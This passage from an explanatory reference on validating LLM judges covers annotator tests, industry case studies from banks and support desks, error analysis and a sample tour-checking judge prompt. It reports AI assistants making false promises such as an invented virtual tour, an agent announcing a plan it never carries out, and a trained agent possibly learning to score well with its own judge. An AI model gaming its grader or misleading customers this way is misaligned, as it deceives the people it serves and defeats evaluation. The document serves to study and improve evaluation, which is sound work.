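| Verdict on the 40 borderline replies | Passes all | Fails all |
| Mistakes on the other 160 | 10 | 0 |
| Agreement with the forced labels | 95% | 80% |
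| Share of verdicts that experts consider reasonable | 95% | 100% |

A team using the forced labels would choose Judge A, although all of the real mistakes are its own.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices lose information in this way even if graders never make careless mistakes. They suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling graders to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. Graders can also mark every verdict they would accept. In the researchers' simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. With a "maybe" option, one rating per item worked about as well as three without it.

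The researchers also tested five judges on whether online comments were toxic. The existing human labels combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", so nobody knew what share of the graders who gave that label would also have accepted "toxic". They tried several values for this share. At 30%, the usual measure of agreement selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose decisions to allow or block a comment matched people's 55% of the time, while Mistral Small's matched 84% of the time. The paper's claim that standard validation can choose a judge that performs 34% worse comes from this difference.

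If the hidden share was 20% or less, Claude was the best choice and the usual measure correctly selected it. The researchers had no human data on the real share, so they asked the judges to estimate it. Two gave estimates above 30%, and three gave estimates of about 10% or less. The result shows that the usual method can go badly wrong, but not how often.

It helps a product team to ask why a grader is unsure. If the grader doesn't know whether a building offers virtual tours, someone can look it up. The company can write a rule for whether a text message should list three vacant apartments or all of them. If neither remedy works, the team can accept both verdicts on that reply and leave it out when calculating the catch rate. The judge can still return only pass or fail, as Husain and Shankar recommend, while the people who label its test set can also answer "maybe".

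### A test for replacing human graders

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a judge is good enough to use, which a kappa or an agreement rate does not. The procedure requires at least three people to grade the same 50 to 100 items, and it tests whether the judge represents the group as well as its individual members do.

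The test leaves out one person at a time. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla grade 100 replies, and the test leaves out Ana first. For each reply, it compares how well the judge and Ana each match Ben and Carla. Suppose the judge matches them better on 8 replies, Ana matches them better on 12, and the judge and Ana tie on the other 80. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good as Ana on 88% of the replies, and Ana is at least as good as the judge on 92%.

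The judge does not have to beat Ana outright. Because it costs less than a person, the test gives it an allowance, ε. It wins against Ana if the data show, at the chosen level of statistical significance, that

judge's share > Ana's share − ε

The team then repeats the comparison for Ben and Carla, correcting for multiple tests. If the judge wins against at least half of the people (here, at least two of the three), the test supports using it in their place.

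Whether the judge wins can depend on the allowance, ε. In this example the judge is four percentage points behind Ana. If its results against Ben and Carla are the same, it wins with ε set to 0.15 but not with ε set to 0.10, because 100 replies are too few to rule out a true gap larger than 0.10. A team should therefore decide how much worse than a person the judge may be before looking at the results.

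Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four ways of prompting on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one judge passed. This count is generous because several judges had a chance to pass on each dataset. A team that tries many judges should confirm the winner on new examples. Putting graded examples in the prompt generally helped, while asking for step-by-step reasoning or combining several judges did not bring similar gains.

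The original test requires the same people to grade every item, which is awkward for a company whose staff split the grading. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the group stays about as high. Around 100 items were often enough. On real data, LLMs passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task, much as in the medical studies.

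Neither result means that a passing judge will catch rare failures. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla agree on all 100 replies and fail five of them. A judge that approves everything matches each person on 95 replies and does worse on 5. With an allowance of 0.10, this gap of 0.05 is small enough for the judge to win against all three. The basic version of the alternative annotator test would approve this judge even though its catch rate is zero. Calderon and colleagues describe a modified version for data in which one label is much more common than the other, and a team looking for rare failures would need it.

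A set of replies can also contain many kinds of failure but very few of the kind that worries the team. A judge could then miss every false promise of a virtual tour and still agree with the experts on almost every reply. To detect this, the team needs a test set with enough of these promises, labelled by someone who knows which tours each building offers.

Comparisons with doctors and lawyers also test different knowledge from what a judge needs to grade a leasing assistant. Nutritional guidelines and procurement law are public, so a newer model may have learned more of them and may agree with experts more often. That added knowledge would not include the services a landlord provides. But once the team supplies a list of them, checking a reply against it is much easier than grading a legal judgment. A judge's score against dietitians or lawyers could therefore underestimate or overestimate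 how well it will grade a leasing assistant.

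## Judges in deployed support systems

Some companies have tested judges on conversations from their own support desks, where graders need to know the product as well as the subject. The most detailed report comes from T-Tech. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers bank customers' questions about a referral scheme, which pays people a bonus for inviting friends. The agent can look up a customer's applications and search documents about the scheme, but it can't change anything in an account.

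GPT-5.5 judges the agent's answers. It receives the conversation, the business rules, descriptions of the agent's tools, the results those tools returned, and the final answer. The conversation shows the judge what the customer wants but does not count as evidence. With this rule, the judge should not conclude that virtual tours exist just because a tenant mentioned one.

The judge checks for four kinds of error. The last column of the table shows how often it found each kind in the final agent's answers during a test on 500 past conversations.

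| Error | What it looks like | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge | The answer makes a claim that none of the evidence supports | 0.8% |
| Distortion | The documents say a status updates within 96 hours, and the answer promises the bonus within 96 hours | 8.0% |
| Contradiction | The answer conflicts with the evidence | 0.2% |
| Broken rule | The answer tells an invited friend what the inviter earns, or omits something the rules require | 6.3% |
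| Any of these | | 8.6% |

One answer can have several errors. The check for broken rules covers more than groundedness, because an answer can repeat a tool result exactly and still reveal something the customer should not know.

### True claims that look invented

Before training the agent on human operators' replies, Stoianov and colleagues checked how much of the content the agent could have verified. They split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and compared each claim with the agent's documents and tool records. These sources fully supported 74.8% of the claims, but only 54.8% of the replies contained no unresolved claims.

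Of the roughly 2,190 claims without full support, about 1,130 concerned a customer's own records, such as the deadline on an application. About 580 were general facts missing from the documents, and about 480 concerned how the support desk handles cases, such as whether it can reconsider a decision. Operators could consult internal records that the agent couldn't. A manual check suggested that operators were wrong in at most about 5% of the examples inspected, so most of the claims without full support were probably true.

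Suppose an operator sees in an internal system that a bonus will arrive on Friday and tells the customer so. A judge with only the agent's sources would find no support for the date, so it couldn't tell this true promise from an invented one. The same lack of information can make such a judge miss a false promise, as the apartment example showed.

The flag is still useful when the agent makes the claim, because an agent that can't see the payment has no grounds for promising Friday. But an unsupported claim may still be true, so a team that counts every flag as a false statement will overestimate how often it misinforms customers.

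*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with a chatbot for consumer complaints in India. The detector flagged an email address in a draft letter because it was not in the legal documents, even though the user had typed it earlier in the conversation. A judge needs to know which source counts for which kind of claim, because the conversation is good evidence of a customer's email address but poor evidence of what a company offers.

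Human reviewers found that about 54% of that detector's flags were correct. They estimated its catch rate at 81% with one model and 94% with another. These catch rates may be too high, because the reviewers started from the detector's output and could easily have missed what it missed.

### Using flags to repair the documentation

A separate LLM judge called Walker, built on GPT-5.2, checked the operators' claims. It labeled each claim as supported, partly supported or not found, and recorded the source. In a test on 100 examples, it caught 90% of the gaps in the evidence (recall), and 66% of its flags were correct (precision). The developers had tuned it to miss few gaps and accepted more false alarms because people would review the flags.

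If Walker's error rates on the 100 examples held for all the claims, about 1,450 of the 2,190 flags would be real gaps, and Walker would have missed about 160 others. The agent's sources would then fully support a little over 81% of the claims, rather than 74.8%.

Walker's report groups claims that lack the same supporting information. An editor reads five examples from each group and looks for that information. Sometimes it is already in the agent's documents and Walker missed it, and sometimes it is in another company document. If nobody has written the rule down, the editor asks the team responsible and adds it. An editor added the 96-hour rule this way after Walker found no source for an operator's statement about it. When the missing information is in customer records, developers extend the agent's tools instead.

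The share of supported claims and questions rose from 60.0% in a pilot to 75.9% after the revisions. This comparison gives only a rough measure of improvement, because each run used different replies and the checking instructions changed. The work took only about a day of report analysis, an estimated five days of editing and a week of tool development.

The experiments with references showed how much correct information helps a judge, but a company has to collect it first. Operators' replies are a good source because they contain the facts that customers asked about. Collecting information this way will miss any rule that never came up in the sampled replies, and someone has to edit the results, since about a third of Walker's flags were wrong.

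### Agreement with the support-quality team

Stoianov and colleagues used 660 answers to develop the GPT-5.5 judge and then tested it on 1,025 others. Three to five members of the company's support-quality team had reviewed each answer, and an answer counted as a failure if at least one of them reported an error. The published rates imply these counts:

| | Team: error | Team: no error |
|---|---|---|
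| **Judge: flagged** | 523 | 107 |
| **Judge: passed** | 184 | 211 |
| **Total** | 707 | 318 |

The judge's catch rate was 74%, its good-output pass rate was 66%, and kappa was 0.378. The judge agreed with the team on 72% of the answers, but a judge that flagged every answer would have agreed on 69%, because failures were common in this set.

The team had live customer records, while the judge had only what the agent had retrieved, so some disagreements could reflect this difference in evidence. The researchers read all 291 disagreements to find the causes.

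| What the audit found | Who had flagged the answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer omitted required information, and the team missed it | Judge | 40 |
| The answer added something unsupported but harmless | Judge | 67 |
| The answer had a real error, and the judge missed it | Team | 103 |
| The labelling software had corrupted a currency symbol | Team | 70 |
| Other | Team | 11 |

In the 70 currency cases, the agent wrote the amounts correctly, but reviewers saw garbled symbols on their screens and marked them as errors. Agreement rates alone would not reveal such a fault.

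The judge's most serious failure was missing 103 errors. The audit doesn't separate errors that could be found only in the live records from those the judge could have found in the evidence it had, so it is unclear whether giving the judge more data or using a better model would help more.

Agreement could be misleading too. The researchers reread 124 answers that both the judge and the team had flagged, and for which the judge had reported only broken rules. The two had identified the same problem in just 32. In 69, the judge had found a real violation, while the team had reacted to a corrupted currency symbol. These cases count as agreement only because the comparison uses the verdicts, not the reasons for them.

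### Why corrected labels can flatter a judge

The researchers then corrected 110 labels (the 40 missed omissions and the 70 currency errors) and recalculated kappa, which rose from 0.378 to 0.619. On the corrected labels, the judge's catch rate would be 83% and its good-output pass rate 81%.

Each correction may be justified, but the researchers changed labels only where the judge and the team had disagreed. They did not look for mistakes among the 211 answers that both passed, or among 399 of the 523 that both flagged.

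This procedure would raise even a useless judge's scores. Suppose 1,000 replies have human labels, 20% of which are wrong, and the judge flips a coin. It disagrees with the labels on about 500 replies, and about 100 of those labels are wrong. Correcting them raises agreement from 50% to 60% and kappa from 0 to 0.2, although the judge is still right only half the time. The other 100 wrong labels remain uncorrected because the coin happened to match them.

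Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives special attention to its problems. A related risk is review bias, which *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes in research on police drug tests. Someone who knows the result of one test may interpret the other so that the two agree. An auditor who has read a judge's explanation may likewise find it easier to see the error it describes.

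Stoianov and colleagues publish both kappa values and fairly call the higher one "counterfactual". The original kappa is probably too low and the corrected one probably too high. The currency errors would be easy to correct without bias, because a program could find every answer with a corrupted symbol and reviewers could relabel them without seeing the judge's verdicts. Correcting the omissions without bias would require a blind review that also covered answers on which the judge and the team had agreed.

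With either set of labels, the error rates from this test don't seem to apply to the final agent. The judge wrongly flagged 34% of the good answers in the test, or 19% with the corrected labels, but it flagged only 8.6% of all the final agent's answers. The test answers contained far more errors, and even the good ones may have been harder to judge.

The 8.6% figure depends heavily on which model is the judge. When the researchers gave other models the same answers and instructions, GPT-5.2 flagged 9.5%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 1.7% and Kimi K3 1.5%. All four judges flagged fewer answers from the final agent than from an agent trained to imitate GPT-5.5. This supports using the judge to compare versions, but 8.6% is not a reliable estimate of how many answers mislead customers.

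### Turning 674 reviews into specific checks

Early versions of the agent learned from a general score for following the rules. To replace that score, the researchers had support-quality assessors read 674 answers and comment on what was wrong. The assessors noted, for example, that the agent confused the inviter with the invited friend, didn't say when a bonus would arrive, or ignored a customer's frustration. The researchers used a language model to help group the comments, removed matters of taste such as greetings, and wrote 14 yes-or-no checks. A program handled some of the checks, and an LLM judge handled the others.

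They then ran the checks on the agent's answers and on operators' replies to the same conversations. They kept the ten checks that flagged more than 5% of the agent's answers and did so clearly more often than for the operators' replies. This removes checks that mostly penalise normal practice, but it would also remove a check for a real failure that the agent and the operators commit equally often.

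In training, the new checks and a penalty for not addressing the customer's need replaced the general score. The GPT-5.5 judge then flagged 8.1% of answers, down from 12.3%, and another GPT-5.5 judge rated 70.5% of outcomes as meeting the customer's need, up from 60.5%. Results from real customers are better evidence than these figures, because GPT-5.5 also supplied the scores used in training, and the agent may partly have learned to get high scores from that model, as the auditor in *PROBE* did with its judge.

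### Offline scores and live outcomes

In a nine-day trial, T-Tech randomly assigned 19,118 customers to its old rule-based bot or to one of four agents. One of these, the operator-style agent, had learned to match templates of good operator answers as well as to follow the rules and the evidence. Before the trial, a judge used the templates as a guide to compare this agent with the final agent, and preferred the operator-style agent in 74.2% of non-tied comparisons. The judge agreed reasonably well with people's choices on 1,500 pairs of answers (kappa 0.63).

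| Agent | Flagged for errors (offline) | Met the customer's need (offline) | Closed without an operator (live) | Critical errors found by people (live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16–18% | 83–86% | 85.2% | Not reported |
| Trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| Operator-style | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% | 2.8% |
| Final | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% | 0.9% |

The operator-style agent closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the other agent. With about 3,800 customers per agent, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A judge can therefore agree with people about which answer is better and still poorly predict which agent will resolve more cases.

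Neither judge's offline scores predicted how the four agents would rank in live use. The hallucination judge's results were partly informative, since it had flagged the operator-style agent far more often than the final one. But GPT-5.5 closed the most conversations even though its answers were flagged about twice as often as the final agent's. The judge of customers' needs gave the final agent the lowest score of the four, although that agent closed more conversations than two of the others.

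The live measure can also miss failures, because a customer who believes a false promise has no reason to ask for an operator. Nurture Boss's nonexistent virtual tour might have counted as a success. Stoianov and colleagues therefore also tracked repeat contacts and had people review conversations. In a later eight-day test against the old bot, the final agent raised the share of conversations closed without an operator from 63.3% to 80.8%, while repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments.

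Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, reports a closer match between offline and live results. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes using judges to check for specific failures, such as not verifying a customer's details before acting. Versions of a card-delivery agent with larger drops in judged failures also had larger gains in customer satisfaction.

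Checks for specific failures may be more useful than a judge of style. But the first version of Nubank's agent could only search documents and transfer customers to a person, so adding almost any useful ability should have improved both measures. Nubank also used the judges' scores to rule out unpromising versions, so customers never tested any that the judges might have wrongly rejected.

A follow-up, *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), compared judge scores on simulated and real conversations for four versions of the agent and found a correlation of 0.74. With only four versions, a correlation at least that strong in either direction would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The same judge scored both sets of conversations, so an error it always missed would not lower the correlation, and the result is therefore more informative about the simulator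 than about the judge.

### What 88% agreement leaves unknown

Dell's test of its judge is much smaller than T-Tech's. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026) had GPT-4 grade replies to technical support requests. The judge received the case description, the conversation and the retrieved documents, and gave each reply eight scores between 0 and 1. Two experts reviewed 60 replies using the same information. The judge agreed with them 88% of the time on hallucination, 91% on the correct use of identifiers such as error codes, and 84% on whether the steps suited the case.

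If all 60 replies counted, 88% means 53 agreements and 7 disagreements. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 94%. The paper doesn't give the number of failures, and very different judges could produce the same figure:

| Real failures among 60 replies | Failures caught | False alarms | Agreement | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 88% | 0% |
| 20 | 17 | 4 | 88% | 85% |

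The zero in the table is an extreme case. The judge's average hallucination scores were between 0.69 and 0.76, so it found fault with many replies. But the experts gave yes-or-no verdicts, and the paper doesn't state the threshold at which the judge's score counted as a "no". A different threshold would change the catch rate.

The paper also compares the judge with "the majority human vote", but two experts have no majority when they disagree. The 84% agreement cannot be out of 60 replies, since 50 agreements would be 83% and 51 would be 85%. Perhaps Chhabra and colleagues left out the replies on which the experts disagreed, which would raise the agreement.

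*CXBench* (2026), a test of whether customer-service agents follow required procedures, reports the same 88% but gives the counts. One expert graded 120 traces and failed 93 of them. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught 83 of the failures (89%) and passed 23 of the 27 good traces (85%). But 10 of the 33 traces it passed were failures, so its passes were wrong 30% of the time on this set. The researchers had used the same traces to refine the judge, so it may do worse on new ones.

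Other companies report equally broad figures. *SkillForge* (2026), which describes an agent for cloud technical support, reports "over 90% agreement" with two experts on "a sample subset". Gupta and colleagues report accuracies between 73% and 89% for four of Nubank's judges. The 89% comes from the check on verifying customers' details, for which they had 90 labelled examples and set aside 30%, or 27, for testing. The judge got 24 of these right. Only six of the 27 had the rarer verdict, so the judge may have recognised all six or as few as three.

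T-Tech's judge had the lowest scores, with 72% agreement and a kappa of 0.378. But T-Tech tested it on 1,025 answers, published rates from which readers can reconstruct every count, and looked for the cause of each disagreement. The higher figures from Dell and *SkillForge* don't show that their judges are better. Companies, like researchers, may also prefer to publish the tests that went well.

### Warnings that did not stop a release

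In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) report poor results for the automated release check at their company, Lumivate. They tested Lumivate's agent, which takes food and drink orders, on conversations generated by a program. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the check had caught two. In another, the reviewers found 23 defects, and the check had caught none.

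The release check didn't use the LLM judge's scores, so these figures aren't catch rates for the judge. The check failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The judge graded intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. It wrote such notes on 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of them described problems with the cart or with confirming an order. The judge had no suitable category for these problems, so it recorded 113 of the 114 under brand voice, and none affected the release check.

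Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the system did not act on them. That is plausible, but they classified the judge's notes by keyword and did not check each one against human labels. A judge that flags a possible bug in 57% of conversations may also raise many false alarms, and connecting it to the release check could block a lot of good work. It remains unknown what share of real defects the judge catches and what share of good outputs it passes.

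*RAGAL* (2026) describes a government agency that uses a judge more cautiously with its technical support assistant. The judge compares the assistant's answers with how staff resolved real support tickets. People audited its first 21 corrected verdicts and found about 76% of them sound. In one case, the judge failed an answer that matched the real solution almost word for word. The agency now bases decisions on totals for each application, and a person must confirm a single verdict before anyone edits the assistant's documents because of it. The totals can still be wrong if the judge errs more often in one direction than the other.

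## Manual review and the judges built from it

Lumivate's judge recorded cart problems under brand voice because it had no better category for them. The company could have added one, but only after somebody noticed the problems. Teams usually discover failures like this by reading outputs, and reading them also changes what they want a judge to check.

### People revise their criteria as they grade

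*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of EvalGen, an interface that helps developers build automatic checks. GPT-4 reads the application's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidates that best match those marks.

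Nine people who had built LLM products tried it for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's instructions were to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets, and not to extract hashtags as entities.

Five of the nine changed their criteria while grading, adding new ones when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreting existing ones. Two of them at first failed any output with an entity that was not a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

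Participants also interpreted the hashtag rule in two ways. Given "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same code, which searched for the hash sign and so matched only the second participant's grades.

Shankar and colleagues call this change in standards *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading.

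Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants would have settled on fixed criteria after another hour or two, because people were adapting their criteria to what the model produced, and a new model or prompt will produce something different. The sessions were too short to test this. The participants were also volunteers, and most had not chosen the task they worked on, so their views may have been less settled than those of someone who runs the product.

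Experts can be inconsistent even when they grade their own products. Phillip Carter, who graded Honeycomb's queries, says in hamel.dev's guide to judges that reading the judge's critiques "made me realize I wasn't being consistent" about some edge cases. This probably improved his labels, but it also means that agreement between judge and expert can rise because the expert has started to grade more like the judge.

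### What a rubric written in advance leaves out

A rubric written before Nurture Boss launched its leasing assistant might have required polite replies, correct rents, and a booking whenever someone asked for a tour. The conversation about the virtual tour would have met all three requirements. People at the company knew that the property gave tours only in person, but they had no reason to write this down until the assistant offered a virtual one.

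Some rules do cover failures nobody has seen. For example, the leasing prompt allows the assistant to offer only the services on a list. A company can write this rule because it can list all its services, but it can't list every way a conversation might go wrong. The services rule would not have caught the assistant booking a second visit instead of moving the first.

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from spreadsheets. Someone asks for a column of totals. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the correct numbers, so only the first will update when the figures change. A rubric that checks the column's name and values gives both full marks. Comparing the two attempts makes the missing criterion obvious.

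The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol write rubrics for 259 spreadsheet tasks and use them to judge the work of three models. It passed 42.6% of 312 wrong outputs when it wrote the rubrics from only the task and the original workbook. It passed 29.5% when it had also checked the rubrics against an attempted solution and revised them where necessary.

Seeing the attempt may not explain this improvement, because the better rubrics also came from a more detailed prompt and a writer who knew how the correct workbook differed from the original. Revising a rubric after seeing a single attempt left the grading unchanged. Attempts from three model families were more useful and led to revisions of 29 of the 259 rubrics. In a comparison on 27 of those tasks, the revised rubrics covered 48.6% of the required fixes, up from 38.5%.

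Comparing attempts can expose a failure only when the attempts differ. Some of the revised rubrics got worse, for instance by accepting a mistake that all three models had made. If every version of a leasing assistant promised virtual tours, comparing them would not reveal that the promise was false. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) warns that a rubric revised by the same model family it grades can absorb that family's standard.

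### Error analysis step by step

Husain and Shankar teach a method for finding failures called *error analysis*, which they adapted from qualitative research in the social sciences. The numbers below are practitioners' advice based on consulting and teaching, and no experiment has shown that they are right.

The hamel.dev FAQ suggests starting with a pool of about 100 traces that cover different users and tasks. A coding agent can group similar traces and choose some from each group. If the product has no users yet, the team can invent requests and run them through the real system, although this won't show how often a failure will occur in real use.

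Someone who knows the product reads at least 30 traces without suggestions from a model and writes **free notes** on whatever makes the product worse. On the virtual-tour trace, Husain wrote that the assistant can't reschedule and that tours are only in person. He didn't try to work out the cause. If one error leads to others, noting the first is usually enough. The FAQ also recommends recording problems the model didn't cause, such as a support agent that can't provide a tracking link because nobody gave it access to one.

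In *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain says that scanning a trace takes about 30 seconds for someone familiar with the system prompt. That seems quick for a trace like this one, where the second booking appears only in the tool calls.

Husain asked Claude to propose five or six categories for his notes on about 40 errors. Some were too vague to use. Shankar said that if Husain asked her to label traces with "temporal issues", she would not know what he meant, whereas "date formatting error" would be clear. After editing the categories, Husain had a model assign each note to one of them. Shankar recommends including a "none of the above" option, because notes assigned to it may show that a category is missing.

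Counting the failures in each category showed that problems with the flow of conversation were more common than failures to hand a person over to staff. But Husain points out that a team might work on handoffs first if those failures do more harm. Counts from a deliberately varied sample don't give failure rates for normal traffic, because the sample contains a larger share of unusual traces.

After a person reviews the first 30 traces, an agent can search the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. The review ends when further traces reveal no new types of failure and don't change the existing types, which researchers call *saturation*.

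Manual review can reach saturation and still miss a failure. If a failure occurs in a share *f* of traces, the chance that *n* random traces contain no example of it is (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Share of traces with the failure | Chance that 30 traces miss it | Chance that 100 traces miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | almost 0% |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 55% | 13% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% |

Thirty traces will therefore reveal most of the common failures, but a reviewer can reach saturation without seeing some rare ones. A varied sample may catch more of the rare failures if they occur in unusual conversations, but it won't help much with a false promise in a conversation that looks ordinary.

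### Can a model do the first reading?

Many teams don't take the time to read traces by hand, and nobody can read every trace from a busy product. Several research groups have therefore tried to discover failures automatically.

*CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool in which an LLM judge criticises each output. A second step condenses the criticisms into a list of recurring issues and counts the outputs with each one. The tool analysed the answers that Microsoft's Phi-4 model gave to technical support questions. It reported that 5.1% of the answers failed to mention unsupported features or limitations, although nobody had instructed it to check for this.

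Twelve AI practitioners and researchers who tried CLEAR rated it higher on average for saving time (4.25) than for trustworthiness (3.83), and some found the issues it reported vague. Yehudai and colleagues did not compare these issues with ones people had found. They found that CLEAR missed some unsupported claims with a general prompt but reported them when given criteria for the task.

*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026) compares models directly with people. The researchers identified the main issue in each of 297 outputs from 12 datasets and asked models to do the same. The strongest models named a matching issue in about two thirds of cases, according to another model that compared the descriptions.

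The reports could be very useful. On one set of questions about dates, the first report showed that most apparent failures were correct answers in the wrong format. Two rounds of changes based on such reports raised the score from 4% to 62%.

However, the models in this study had an easier job than someone reading live traces, because they received a correct answer for each question and saw only outputs that had already scored badly. In preliminary tests without this filtering, models tended to make up issues for correct outputs. The two-thirds figure therefore measures how well models explain known failures, rather than how well they find them. The models also grouped issues differently from people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical grouping, GPT-4o scored about 0.14 on the real data.

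*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest case for automation. Much like a human reviewer, the system writes short notes on each trace, groups them, and continues until new batches add few categories. On three public benchmarks, it recovered 73% to 91% of the failure types experts had listed and covered 58% to 88% of their explanations of individual failures.

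It also found failure types that the experts' lists lacked, such as an agent announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out. This resembles the Nurture Boss assistant that promised to check on a bathroom and then did nothing, so a model might well have found that failure without help. However, GPT-5 did the matching, and Lu and colleagues say people should treat the categories as hypotheses to review.

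A good list of failure types can still come with unreliable counts. *Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026) applied a later version of IBM's tool to 117 agent traces that people had labelled. The issues it found covered all 12 relevant error types. But at identifying which traces had which errors, the tool scored 0.497 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are correct. Predicting the four most common errors for every trace scored 0.459. The tool did much better than this guess when every error type counted equally (0.459 against 0.199), so it was picking up some of the rarer ones.

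These studies all used public datasets, so they don't show whether a model would find failures that depend on a company's private facts. A model given the property's records might find an invented tour faster than a person would.

Both sides combine models with human review. Husain and Shankar use models to group notes and search for more examples, and the researchers who built these tools expect people to check the results. The two sides differ mainly on whether a person who knows the product has to read some traces first.

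A company could test this on 300 random traces from its own product. Two people who know the product would independently list the failures. A model would read the same traces three times: alone, with the product's records, and with both the records and a person's notes on 30 other traces. Another expert would check every reported failure without knowing whether a person or the model had found it. The company could compare how many serious failures each approach found, how many false ones it reported, and how many hours it took.

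A second human reviewer matters because a model that finds 70% of one person's failures may be doing as well as another person would. To test whether early suggestions bias people, the company could take a larger group of reviewers and show half of them the model's suggestions before they start reading. If that half found fewer of the failures the model had missed, Husain and Shankar's advice to read unaided would be well supported. The advice would be hard to justify if the model found nearly all the serious failures from the records alone.

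### Turning a finding into a check

The hamel.dev FAQ recommends first fixing any failure with an obvious cause, then using code where a clear rule can detect the failure. An LLM judge takes more work because it needs at least 100 labelled examples and regular maintenance. Husain and Shankar reserve it for failures that require judgment and persist after the team has tried to fix them.

Eugene Yan's *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* recommends writing automatic checks before building a feature. Husain and Shankar generally advise against this because teams can't predict what will break, but they make an exception for known rules such as "never mention competitors". The two approaches overlap in practice because Yan also starts by looking at data. A leasing company knows before launch which tours it gives, so it could write a check for those early and wait for real traces before writing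 others.

The invented tour shows how the three options fit together. If the system prompt doesn't say which tours the property offers, the team can add them from the property's feature list and rename the scheduling tool "book an in-person visit". This may solve most of the problem, but models sometimes ignore instructions, so the team should rerun the conversations that failed.

Next, the team can require the assistant to specify the type of tour whenever it makes a booking. A short program then rejects any type that isn't on the property's feature list. This prevents false bookings if the assistant labels the tour correctly, but it doesn't prevent false statements. In one of Husain's traces, the assistant falsely told someone that the property offered virtual tours. A program could search for those words in replies about properties without virtual tours, but wording is harder to check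 with a fixed rule.

| Reply at a property with only in-person tours | Correct verdict | Search for "virtual tour" |
|---|---|---|
| "Your virtual tour is all set." | Fail | Fail |
| "We don't offer virtual tours, but you can visit on Friday." | Pass | Fail |
| "A colleague can show you the apartment by video call." | Fail | Pass |

If replies like the last two are common, a judge becomes worthwhile. Its prompt can be narrower than the leasing prompt at the start of this reference, which covered every service:

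> You check a leasing assistant's replies for one failure: offering, confirming or describing a kind of tour that this property does not give.
>
> Tours this property gives: {tour types from the property's feature list}
>
> Conversation so far: {messages}
>
> Reply to check: {reply}
>
> FAIL if the reply states or implies that the person can have a tour that is not on the list. A tour by video call counts as a virtual tour.
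>
> PASS if the reply mentions no tour, offers only tours on the list, or says that another kind is unavailable. Ignore all other problems.
>
> First quote any words about tours and compare them with the list. Then write PASS or FAIL.

A program fills in the list for each property, so the judge can distinguish two buildings that have identical conversations when only one building offers virtual tours. If a property's list has no entry for tours, the program should send the trace to a person instead of making the judge guess.

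People find rules like the one about video calls by reading traces. Someone would also have to decide whether a recorded video counts as a tour, and might not think of the question until the assistant offers a recorded video. The team can then add the expert's verdict and reasoning to the judge's prompt as an example.

### One judge for each type of failure

According to the hamel.dev FAQ, the most common mistake with judges is using one judge to catch too many kinds of error. When a judge checks only for invented tours, the team knows what to look for in each flagged answer, and an expert can label examples by answering a single question. A general judge can also be right for the wrong reason, as T-Tech found when its judge and its reviewers flagged the same answers for different problems.

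A single failure type may still include many situations. In *How to Master AI Evals*, Husain shows a judge that checks only whether the assistant should have handed a conversation to a person. Its prompt lists seven kinds of handoff failure, including ignoring a request for a human and mishandling a legal or billing dispute.

hamel.dev's older guide to judges takes a different route. It starts with one judge that gives an overall verdict and adds specialised judges later if the team needs them. This may suit a product like Honeycomb's, where each output is a single database query. A leasing conversation can fail in more unrelated ways, and the newer FAQ recommends a separate judge for each.

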